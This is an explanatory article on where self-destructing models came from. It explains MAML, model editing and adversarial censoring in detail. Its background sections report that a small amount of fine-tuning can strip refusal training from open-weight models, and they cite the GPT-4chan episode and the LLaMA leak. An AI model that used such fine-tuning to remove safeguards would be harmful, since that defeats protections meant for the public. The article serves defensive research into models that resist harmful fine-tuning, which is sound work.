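# From MAML to self-destructing models: the origins of meta-learned resistance to harmful fine-tuning

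## Background: fine-tuning and the problem of released weights

A self-destructing model is a neural network trained to resist being adapted to a harmful purpose that its developer specified in advance. It should still work normally for its intended purpose, but retraining it for the harmful one should be about as expensive as building a model from scratch. Despite the name, the model does not erase any part of itself or stop running. Five researchers at Stanford University (Peter Henderson, Eric Mitchell, Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Chelsea Finn) first presented the idea in 2022 and published a longer version in 2023. Their approach reverses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method that Finn had helped invent in 2017 to make networks easy to retrain.

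### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a sentence written as numbers, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The output depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A small language model has millions of weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Training a network means searching for good values for its weights.

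The search uses a score called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, so lower is better. For a network that chooses between categories, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100%, about 0.69 if it was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight the other way:

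$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\nabla L$ for its gradient. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move.

A toy network has a single weight $w$, which multiplies the input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, $w$ should be 3. Starting from $w = 1$, the output is 2, the loss (the squared error) is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves $w$ to 2.6 and the loss drops to 0.64. With a learning rate of 0.001, $w$ barely moves and the loss is still 15.7. With a learning rate of 0.5, $w$ overshoots to 9 and the loss rises to 144. So people who train networks usually try several learning rates and keep the best.

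The toy example can't show how much the starting point matters. In a real network, two runs on the same data with the same learning rate can end with quite different weights if they start from different weights, and a run with a fixed number of steps can move only a limited distance from where it started.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the head

Pretraining is the long, expensive first round of training. The developer starts with random weights and trains the network on a huge general dataset, using a task that needs no human labelling. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by guessing words hidden from sentences. Most chatbots start by learning to predict the next word. "Self-Destructing Models" calls such large pretrained networks foundation models.

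Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a new and usually much smaller dataset. It uses the same kind of gradient steps as the original training, and only the data and the initialization (the weights from which the run starts) are different.

A model that sorts inputs into categories has two parts. The feature extractor, or body, turns an input into a list of numbers called features. The head is a small final layer that turns the features into an answer. If $f$ is the feature extractor and $g$ the head, the model's answer to an input $x$ is $g(f(x))$. Nearly everything of value in a pretrained model is in the body, so the head can be replaced. Someone who wants BERT to sort film reviews into good and bad discards the layer that predicted hidden words, attaches a new head with two outputs and random weights, and trains on labelled reviews. They may freeze the body and train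 only the head, or update both.

### Why so few examples are enough

A pretrained language model already computes a great deal about grammar, topic and tone, so a new task often needs only a small adjustment. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured how small in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a bigger relative of BERT with hundreds of millions of weights, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, using roughly 3,700 training examples. Training adjusted only a short list of numbers, and a fixed random projection spread these adjustments across all the weights. With about 200 adjustable numbers, the model reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

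The 90 per cent target is easier to reach than it sounds on a yes-or-no question, where guessing already gets half the answers right. The trends are more informative. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa and checked it every 10,000 updates, the number of trainable parameters needed to reach the target kept falling, though the model had never seen the tasks. Among existing models, larger ones needed fewer.

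Another way to price the advantage is in data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some language models on Python code from scratch and others on ordinary text first and Python second. Then they asked how much extra Python the first kind would need to match the second. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python to fine-tune on, the answer was about a thousand times as much. When data is scarce, their fitted rule is

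$$\text{multiplier} \approx k\,\frac{N^{0.38}}{D^{0.82}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the amount of fine-tuning data and $k$ a constant. A model ten times larger makes each example worth about 2.4 times as much. Ten times more data cuts the multiplier by a factor of 6.6. Pretraining therefore helps most the people who have the least data.

Those exponents come only from Python and may not carry over to other tasks, but pretraining reduces the data needed on other tasks too. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), a study of whether language models can work out arithmetic with zero, an untrained model the size of GPT-2 consistently needed more examples than a pretrained one. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model pretrained on electrocardiograms reduced the data needed on all six tasks tested.

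Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning teaches. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that reached strong reasoning performance after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and argues that the ability was already in the pretrained weights and the examples only changed its format. On that view, later training cannot bring out what pretraining never put in. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), however, proves that, at least for very small networks, fine-tuning can add a feature that pretraining missed while leaving the old ones intact, and that it needs less data than training from scratch. The dispute matters for anyone hoping to make a model safe by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining, but it matters less for estimating the resources misuse requires, which are small on either account.

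Fine-tuning an open model makes harmful tasks easier, just as it does useful ones. It helps a hospital with few labelled heart traces, and it also helps a government that wants a classifier to identify dissidents. *Self-Destructing Models* (Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) gives the dissident classifier as an example of what open models make easier, along with drones that hunt targets and drug-discovery systems that design nerve agents.

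### What changes once the weights are public

When a company keeps its weights private, users send text to its servers and get text back. The company can screen what goes in and what comes out, close accounts, and replace a model that misbehaves. It loses most of this control with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review co-authored by Henderson, compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it too sycophantic and inclined to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

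Filters are the first safeguard lost when a model's weights are released, because they are programs separate from the model and a user with the weights can choose not to run them.

Refusal training is more durable in one respect, because it changes the model's weights. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of declining dangerous requests until it learns to decline them. But further fine-tuning can undo this training. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse safeguards in open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless datasets can also accidentally erode safety training, and that a developer's later fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

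Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning onerous. The Stanford researchers already had this modest goal in 2022.

Keeping all weights private would avoid the problem, but outside researchers need weights to study how models work and where they fail. Leaving every capable model in the hands of a few companies would also create other dangers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best private ones.

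### The setting in 2022 and 2023

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan known for racism and conspiracy theories. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that his ten bots then posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all traffic on the board. Kilcher also put the model on the hosting site Hugging Face. The Gradient, an AI magazine, reported over 1,400 downloads before the site cut off access, and several people posted copies elsewhere.

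Kilcher's fine-tuning of GPT-J is a poor illustration of learning from few examples, since it used 134.5 million posts. But the posts came from a dataset that others had already published, and GPT-J could already write English. Kilcher argued in his defence that anyone could do the same harm with GPT-J itself. If he was right, the problem began with the release of the base model.

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered approved researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models, case by case and under a noncommercial licence. Its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), described such models as "ideal for fine-tuning". Within days a 4chan user had posted the weights as a torrent. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model. Meta sent takedown requests, but these could do little about copies people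 had already downloaded. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) to ask what Meta had done to prevent abuse. They acknowledged that open models help researchers find and fix flaws, but complained that models like LLaMA, once released, will always be available to bad actors.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the tools then available against this sort of misuse: export controls, restricted access, licences, filters and safety tuning. Export controls on chips make it more expensive to train a large model from scratch, but not to download a finished one. Restricted access works only until one recipient passes on a copy, and in the meantime it shuts out honest researchers. Licences bind only people who intend to obey them. Filters and safety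 tuning fail in the ways already described. The paper argued that, alongside these tools, policymakers needed new technology with "more precise control over the downstream usage" of open models.

That policy review was new in 2023. The work had first appeared as a short paper at a pretraining workshop at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with Mitchell listed first because the authors drew their order at random. They posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 27 November 2022, three months before the LLaMA leak. The longer version, with Henderson listed first, appeared at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), held on 8–10 August 2023.

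After a release, the person doing the fine-tuning picks the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and the head. The developer controls only the starting weights. Starting weights can hinder fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, when given plenty of Python, did worse after pretraining on text than with no pretraining at all, as if the text had left them with weights from which they struggled to recover. They named the effect ossification. It was unintended, it appeared only in small models with abundant data, and nobody had tried very hard to tune it away. "Self-Destructing Models" aims to create such an obstacle on purpose, by choosing starting weights so that later fine-tuning on a harmful task fails while the model stays good at the task it was built for.

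## How MAML trains a model to be easy to fine-tune

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, wanted a network that could learn a new task from a handful of examples. During training, they simulated fine-tuning on many small tasks, measured how well each run turned out, and adjusted the starting weights so that later runs would go better. They wrote that the method "trains the model to be easy to fine-tune", whereas later researchers adapted this approach to make harmful fine-tuning harder. Meta-learning is training that improves later learning, and "model-agnostic" means that the method works on any network trained with gradient steps.

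### Tasks, inner loop and outer loop

Ordinary training draws examples from a dataset, whereas MAML draws whole tasks from a task distribution, a pool of related tasks that each have their own data and loss. One task might be to tell apart five randomly chosen kinds of object, given one labelled photo of each. The next task would use a different five. The developer keeps some kinds of object out of training and uses them at the end to test the network on new tasks.

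Training begins with random weights $\theta$ and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. For each task $i$, take a few labelled examples and run one or more gradient steps starting from $\theta$. This is the inner loop. It is ordinary fine-tuning, and it produces weights $\theta_i'$ for that task.
3. Take fresh examples from the same task and measure the loss of $\theta_i'$ on them.
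4. Add up those losses, compute the gradient of the sum with respect to $\theta$ (the weights before fine-tuning), and move $\theta$ one step against it. This is the outer loop.
5. Discard every $\theta_i'$ and start again with new tasks.

The examples in step 3 have to be new. Otherwise a starting point could score well just by producing networks that memorise their five photos.

With a single inner step, the whole procedure minimises this meta-objective:

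$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the inner learning rate. Joint training on the same tasks would minimise $\sum_i L_i(\theta)$ instead. The only difference is that MAML computes the loss after the inner step, so its objective does not require $\theta$ itself to be good at any task.

### Where the second derivative comes from

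To carry out step 4, the developer needs the meta-gradient, which is the rate at which the loss after fine-tuning changes as the starting weights change. A network with one weight shows how it works. The inner step gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha L'(\theta)$$

so moving the start by a small amount moves the end point by $1 - \alpha L''(\theta)$ times that amount. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} L(\theta') = \big(1 - \alpha L''(\theta)\big)\, L'(\theta')$$

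$L'(\theta')$ is the ordinary gradient, taken at the weights after fine-tuning. The bracket corrects for the change in the inner step, since different starting weights also have a different gradient. The second derivative $L''$, or the curvature of the loss, is the rate at which the gradient changes.

With many weights, the formula keeps its shape:

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i') = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i(\theta_i')$$

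$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\nabla^2 L_i$ is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives for every pair of weights. The Hessian is computed from the examples used in the inner loop, and the last gradient from the fresh ones. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, but the software never has to write it out. It computes only the product of the Hessian and one list of numbers, which takes one extra backward pass through the network. Each further inner step adds another bracket of the same kind, evaluated at that step's weights, so longer simulations take more time and memory.

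Finn and colleagues also tried leaving out the Hessian, which replaces the bracket with 1. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) calls this version first-order MAML, or FOMAML.

### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose a network has one weight $\theta$ and two possible tasks. The shallow task has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$. The steep task has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 9(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. Fine-tuning is one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1.

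Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses, which is lowest where $\theta + 9(\theta - 1) = 0$. That gives $\theta = 0.9$, close to the steep task's optimum, because errors on the steep task add nine times as much to the loss.

Now take the step into account. On the shallow task the gradient is $\theta$, so one step covers only a tenth of the distance to the answer. On the steep task the gradient is $9(\theta - 1)$, and one step covers nine tenths of it. The losses after the step are therefore

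$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.81\,\theta^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.09\,(\theta-1)^2$$

and their sum is lowest where $0.81\theta + 0.09(\theta - 1) = 0$, at $\theta = 0.1$. The shallow task now counts nine times as much as the steep one. One step nearly solves the steep task from anywhere, so the best place to start is near the answer to the task that a single step barely helps.

| Starting weight | Summed loss before the step | Summed loss after the step |
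|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (joint training) | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 (MAML) | 3.65 | 0.04 |

Before fine-tuning, the MAML start is about eight times worse than the joint one. After one step it is about eight times better. (First-order MAML would settle at $\theta = 0.5$, with a loss after the step of about 0.11.)

MAML's advantage depends on the real fine-tuning resembling the simulated fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, one step solves neither task, and MAML would pick $\theta = 0.88$, almost the same as joint training. At the original rate, 50 steps bring both losses nearly to zero from either starting point. People who want the model to learn can follow the recommended settings, but this is a serious problem for a developer who wants fine-tuning to fail, because whoever does the fine-tuning chooses the settings.

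MAML's advantage in the example also depends on the choice of tasks. If the two curves were equally steep, MAML and joint training would both choose 0.5. In *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) proved for linear regression that MAML gains much over joint training only under two conditions. Gradient descent must solve some tasks faster than others, and the solutions to the slow tasks must lie close together, far from the centre of the solutions to the fast ones. They found signs that the same holds for two-layer networks, and their image experiments led them to emphasise the importance of training MAML on hard tasks.

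For small learning rates there is another way to read the meta-objective. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) expands the loss after one step as

$$L\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta)\big) = L(\theta) - \alpha\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 + \text{terms of order } \alpha^2$$

where $\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2$ is the squared length of the gradient. So a start can do well under MAML either because its loss is already low or because its gradient is long, which means the loss is about to fall quickly. Finn and colleagues describe this as making the loss sensitive to small changes in the weights. In the two-task example the learning rate is too large for anyone to ignore the last terms. For the steep task at $\theta = 0.1$, the three parts are 3.645, −6.561 and 2.952, which add up to the 0.036 that remains after the step.

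### The few-shot results

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on two image collections. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. They trained on 1,200 of the characters and tested on the others. MiniImagenet has colour photographs in 100 classes, and they used 64 of these for training. In an N-way, K-shot task, the network has to tell N new classes apart after fine-tuning on K labelled images of each.

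The network was small, with four convolutional layers (layers that scan an image with small filters) and a head. On MiniImagenet the inner loop took five steps during training and ten at test time, with a learning rate of 0.01, and each task supplied 15 fresh images per class for the outer loop. Training took 60,000 outer steps on a single graphics card. The accuracies on five-way MiniImagenet tasks, where guessing would score 20%, were:

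| Method | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.86% | 49.79% |
| Nearest neighbour | 41.08% | 51.04% |
| Matching networks | 43.56% | 55.31% |
| Meta-learner LSTM | 43.44% | 60.60% |
| First-order MAML | 48.07% | 63.15% |
| MAML | 48.70% | 63.11% |

Matching networks label a new image by comparing it with the labelled ones. The meta-learner LSTM is a second network that produces the weight updates in place of plain gradient steps. MAML beat ordinary fine-tuning by 20 points with one example and 13 points with five, well beyond its margins of error of 1.84 and 0.92 points. Its lead over the LSTM with five examples was modest.

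Omniglot was too easy to show clear differences between the methods. MAML scored 98.7% and 99.9% on five-way tasks with one and five examples per character, and 95.8% and 98.9% on twenty-way tasks. The best rival was less than a point behind each time, and earlier papers had divided the characters differently, so the scores weren't strictly comparable.

First-order MAML did about as well as the full version on MiniImagenet and ran roughly 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggest this is partly because networks of this type are close to linear over short distances, so most of their second derivatives are near zero. The two-task example has strong curvature, so first-order MAML does much worse than the full version there.

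A simpler experiment compares MAML with pretraining more cleanly. Each task was to fit a different sine wave, and the test was to fit a new wave from five points. A network pretrained on all the waves together had an average squared error of 2.41 after one gradient step and 2.19 after ten, while MAML's errors were 0.67 and 0.35. Joint pretraining fails here because the same input has a different right answer in every task, so the network learns something like the average wave. MAML kept improving up to the tenth step, even though its training had simulated only one. The effect of an outer loop can therefore last for somewhat more fine-tuning steps than the loop simulated.

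### Behaviour written in before fine-tuning

The 2017 paper includes an experiment with a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah. Each task rewarded it for running either forwards or backwards, with the direction chosen at random. Before any fine-tuning, the MAML-trained controller earned an average total reward of −51. After one gradient step, it earned 293. The robot's behaviour before the update didn't show how it would run afterwards, but its starting weights already made it possible to adapt in one step.

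Later work relied on the idea that a developer can set a model's weights before fine-tuning to shape how it behaves afterwards. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues credit MAML and related methods with showing this, and their self-destructing model reverses the objective so that fine-tuning on a harmful task goes badly. On some of the robot tasks in the 2017 MAML experiments, the controller learned less well from ordinary pretrained weights than from random ones, which hints that a model's initial weights can hinder later learning.

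Researchers still use this idea to make models adaptable. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a language model whose weights keep changing as it processes a long text. It cites MAML as perhaps the most relevant earlier work, since both use an outer loop to learn the inner loop's starting weights. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) trains starting weights so that a few gradient steps on a set of reasoning attempts lead to a better final solution.

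### Rapid learning or reused features?

MAML's results don't show exactly what the outer loop encodes in the weights. It might prepare the whole network to change quickly, or it might just produce a body whose features already suit every task in the pool, so that only the head needs to learn.

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested this by training networks with MAML as usual and then freezing the body at test time. On five-way MiniImagenet, accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's output before and after the inner loop, on a scale where 1 means identical. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. The head must change because its first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

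They then removed the body from the inner loop during training as well, calling the result ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the same tasks, and each training step ran 1.7 times faster. On the half-cheetah direction task, ANIL earned an average reward of 363, against 170 for MAML, so even the robot's sudden improvement does not require the body of the network to change.

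This narrows the idea without refuting it. The weights before fine-tuning still determine what happens after it, but on these benchmarks they mostly provide good features. Those features are good because of the outer loop. Raghu and colleagues removed the heads from several trained bodies and classified each new image by its similarity to the labelled ones. With one example per class, a MAML-trained body reached 48.4% accuracy. A body trained as an ordinary classifier on all the training classes reached 39.7%, and an untrained body with random weights reached 32.9%. A body trained on all the tasks at once, with no head for each task, reached only 26.5%.

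Although good features in the body are enough to make a task easy to learn, removing them is not enough to make it hard, because fine-tuning can update the body and rebuild them. A defender therefore has to control how the body changes during fine-tuning. MAML's benchmark scores are weak evidence that an outer loop can do this, since the body hardly changed during fine-tuning on those benchmarks.

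*BOIL* (2020) offers better evidence that an outer loop can shape how a model's body changes, at least when the aim seems to be to help it learn. It freezes the head in the inner loop and updates only the body, so any adaptation has to come from changed features. *Meta-ticket* (2022) notes that BOIL outperformed both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images, and suggests that reusing features may not be the best strategy in that setting. Raghu and colleagues had already pointed out that they mainly studied standard benchmarks.

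### From learning rates to edits

MAML trains only the starting weights and leaves the inner learning rate to the developer. The choice matters a good deal. When Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, raised the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 in their own sine-wave test, MAML's error rose from 1.13 to 1.77. Their method, Meta-SGD, has the outer loop learn the rates as well:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \circ \nabla L(\theta)$$

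Here $\alpha$ is a list with one learning rate per weight, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Some weights can then change a lot while others barely change, so the step no longer has to follow the gradient's direction. After a single step, Meta-SGD scored 50.47% and 64.03% on the five-way MiniImagenet tasks, while MAML limited to one step scored 44.40% and 61.11%. Meta-SGD's lead over the original multi-step MAML is within the margins of error, so the gain is mainly in speed.

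The learning rates that Meta-SGD learns help only if the person fine-tuning the model uses them. Meta-SGD is therefore relevant to a defence mostly because it shows that an outer loop can train other parts of the fine-tuning procedure along with the initial weights.

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, applied the same approach to a different problem. Suppose a finished image classifier gets one photo wrong. A few gradient steps on that photo will correct the answer, but they may also spoil answers to unrelated photos. Sinitsin and colleagues trained networks to take such corrections well, using an objective with three parts:

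$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{edit}}(\theta') + c_{\text{loc}}\,L_{\text{loc}}(\theta, \theta')$$

$L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss on the network's normal task before any edit. $L_{\text{edit}}$ is positive if the edited weights $\theta'$ still give the wrong answer after a set number of steps, ten in the first experiment. $L_{\text{loc}}$ measures how much the edit changed the predictions on other inputs. The two constants set the terms' relative weights. MAML's meta-objective has no equivalent of $L_{\text{base}}$, which is why the starting weights in the two-task example could perform so poorly before the step. A developer who releases a model needs it to work before anyone fine-tunes it, and this objective shows how to train for that and for a particular response to fine-tuning at the same time.

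On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the two aims hardly conflicted. An ordinary network had a test error of 6.3%, and a typical edit with the best editing procedure changed that error by 1.77 percentage points. The specially trained network had an error of 6.31%, and a typical edit changed it by only 0.86 points. Weighting $L_{\text{loc}}$ ten times more heavily reduced the change to 0.65 points but raised the error before editing to 7.19%. In German-to-English translation, the method more than halved the damage per edit with no loss of quality.

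Results were more mixed on the much larger ImageNet collection. Sinitsin and colleagues started from a pretrained network, ResNet-18, and prepared one of its existing blocks of layers for editing, but this only reduced damage per edit from 3.89 to 3.78 points. Damage fell to 0.57 only when they added a new layer for the edits. Part of that gain came from the extra training alone, since a network with the same new layer but no preparation for edits had damage of 2.80. Preparing a pretrained network's existing layers therefore doesn't necessarily change much about how it responds to fine-tuning.

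The other difficulty was the time and memory that training required. Preparing the CIFAR-10 network made training about 2.5 times slower, even with edits limited to one part of the network, and memory became the bottleneck for language models. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) could not run their version of Sinitsin's method on models with billions of weights, although they note that memory-saving techniques might have reduced the problem. Their alternative, MEND, trains small separate networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better-targeted edit. The original model's weights stay fixed during this training, so MEND needs no second derivatives.

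For a single example, the gradient of a layer with $d \times d$ weights is the product of two lists of $d$ numbers, one from the layer's input and one from the error signal at its output. MEND's editor network can therefore process $2d$ numbers instead of $d^2$. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, MEND's edits succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 80% for plain fine-tuning, and did about a quarter as much damage to the model's other predictions. Sinitsin's method, which writes the response to edits into the model's own weights, still fitted in memory on distilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights. There it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 86% for MEND, and did less damage.

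A developer trying to stop harmful fine-tuning can't use MEND's method of reducing computation. Its editor networks are separate from the model, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out, as they can a filter. Any resistance has to be in the weights themselves, which requires the computationally demanding kind of training that MEND avoids. Mitchell, Finn and Manning worked on both projects and knew how much computation that training takes. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues limited the computation for the self-destructing model by using BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT.

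## Adversarial censoring, and why retraining undoes it

The training method for self-destructing models, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), takes its outer loop from MAML. Adversarial censoring comes from research on fairness and privacy. A bank that wants its loan decisions not to depend on gender can't achieve this by deleting the gender column, because gender can often be predicted from the other columns. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained the feature extractor so that a classifier could not predict a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the extracted features.

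### The min-max objective

Edwards and Storkey attached two heads to one feature extractor. One does the desired task. The other, which they called the adversary, predicts the attribute from the same features. Leaving out an optional term that rewards features for preserving the input, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\big[L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\phi)\big]$$

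$\theta$ is the weights of the feature extractor and the task head, and $\phi$ is the adversary's weights. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's loss, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective favours hiding the attribute. Because of the minus sign, maximising over $\phi$ lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$, which makes the adversary as accurate as the current features allow. Minimising over $\theta$ then changes the features so that the task loss falls and the adversary's loss rises. For an attribute with two equally common values, the ideal result is an adversary loss of 0.69, the loss from giving each value a probability of 0.5.

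Without the task loss, the problem would have a trivial solution, since features that are the same for every input hide everything.

Retraining the adversary to its optimum after every change in the features is impractical, so Edwards and Storkey alternated one gradient step for the adversary with one for the rest of the network. They did not prove that this converges. The adversary and the feature extractor also have to stay balanced, because an adversary that is too good gives the extractor only weak gradients, and one that is too poor gives it gradients with no useful information. The method beat an earlier fairness technique in most comparisons on census records, where the task was to predict income while hiding gender, and on hospital records, where it was to predict readmission while hiding race.

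### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a way to do both updates at once. They wanted a classifier trained on one collection of images, such as synthetic ones, to work on another collection without labels. To get this, they trained features that did not reveal which collection an image came from. The updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha \nabla_\phi L_{\text{adv}}$$

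Standard training software updates all the weights to lower a single loss, but here the feature extractor has to raise the adversary's loss while the adversary lowers it. Ganin and Lempitsky put an extra layer between the features and the adversary. This layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients coming back by $-\lambda$. Ordinary training on the sum of the two losses then performs both updates.

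### Three claims about a censored network

A developer who reports that censoring worked might mean any of these, from easiest to hardest to achieve:

- **The training adversary fails.** The classifier that took part in training can no longer predict the attribute.
- **A fresh classifier fails.** Someone freezes the finished feature extractor, trains a new classifier on its features, and still can't predict the attribute.
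- **The fine-tuned network fails.** Someone trains a new head and the feature extractor together, and even then can't predict the attribute.

A toy network shows why they differ. Each input is a pair of independent numbers, $t$ and $s$, each either 1 or −1. The desired task is to report $t$, and the attribute to hide is $s$. The feature extractor leaves $t$ unchanged and multiplies $s$ by a weight $w$, so the features are $t$ and $ws$. The adversary multiplies $ws$ by its own weight $v$ and takes the sign of the result as its guess for $s$. Its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-vw})$.

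If $w$ and $v$ are both 1, the adversary is always right. If training then moves $w$ to −1 before $v$ catches up, the adversary is always wrong, but a fresh classifier with $v = -1$ is always right. Training the adversary further would make $v$ negative too, and $w$ would then move again. With small steps and equal learning rates, the pair $(w, v)$ moves around a circle, passing through $w = 0$, the only value that hides $s$, without stopping there. The adversary may therefore fail at a given moment only because $v$ has not yet caught up with $w$.

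*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports this happening in a real network. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues tried a loss that penalised the feature extractor whenever the adversary gave the correct answer a high probability. With two-valued attributes, the network learned features that made the adversary predict the opposite value, and a fresh classifier could still recover the attribute. They kept this loss only for a dataset with three gender labels.

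Now suppose training does stop at $w = 0$. The features are $t$ and 0, and no classifier can predict $s$ from them better than chance. But someone with the weights can unfreeze $w$. With a new head at $v = 1$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is −0.5, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ to 0.05, and the network then predicts $s$ correctly every time. A head at $v = -1$ works just as well, because $w$ then moves to −0.05. Only a head weight of exactly 0 would prevent the network from learning, and whoever is fine-tuning can choose another value. Retraining can recover $s$ because censoring removed it only from the features, and it is still in the input.

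### Testing with fresh classifiers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether beating the training adversary was enough to hide the attributes. They trained a small language network on about 160,000 tweets to predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative (judged by emojis they had removed) or whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the tweet author's race, gender and age. Each had two values, and they balanced the data so that guessing would score 50%.

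With gradient reversal, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, which they called the attacker, on its features. In the experiment on sentiment and race, after 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0% and the attacker 56.0%, although the two had the same architecture and the same training and test tweets. The attacker beat chance in every setting:

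| Desired task | Hidden attribute | Attacker, no censoring | Attacker, after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Censoring removed some information about race but hardly any about gender or age. Attackers that Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested on the network's own training tweets did even better, at 58.1% to 64.3%. This ruled out the explanation that censoring had worked on the training tweets and failed only on new ones.

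Elazar and Goldberg tried strengthening the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raising $\lambda$, and training against several adversaries at once, with mixed results. In the sentiment experiment, five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could not learn its main task, and with $\lambda = 5$ its sentiment accuracy fell to chance. No setting removed the attribute completely. Elazar and Goldberg advised developers not to trust the adversary's score and to check the features with a separately trained attacker.

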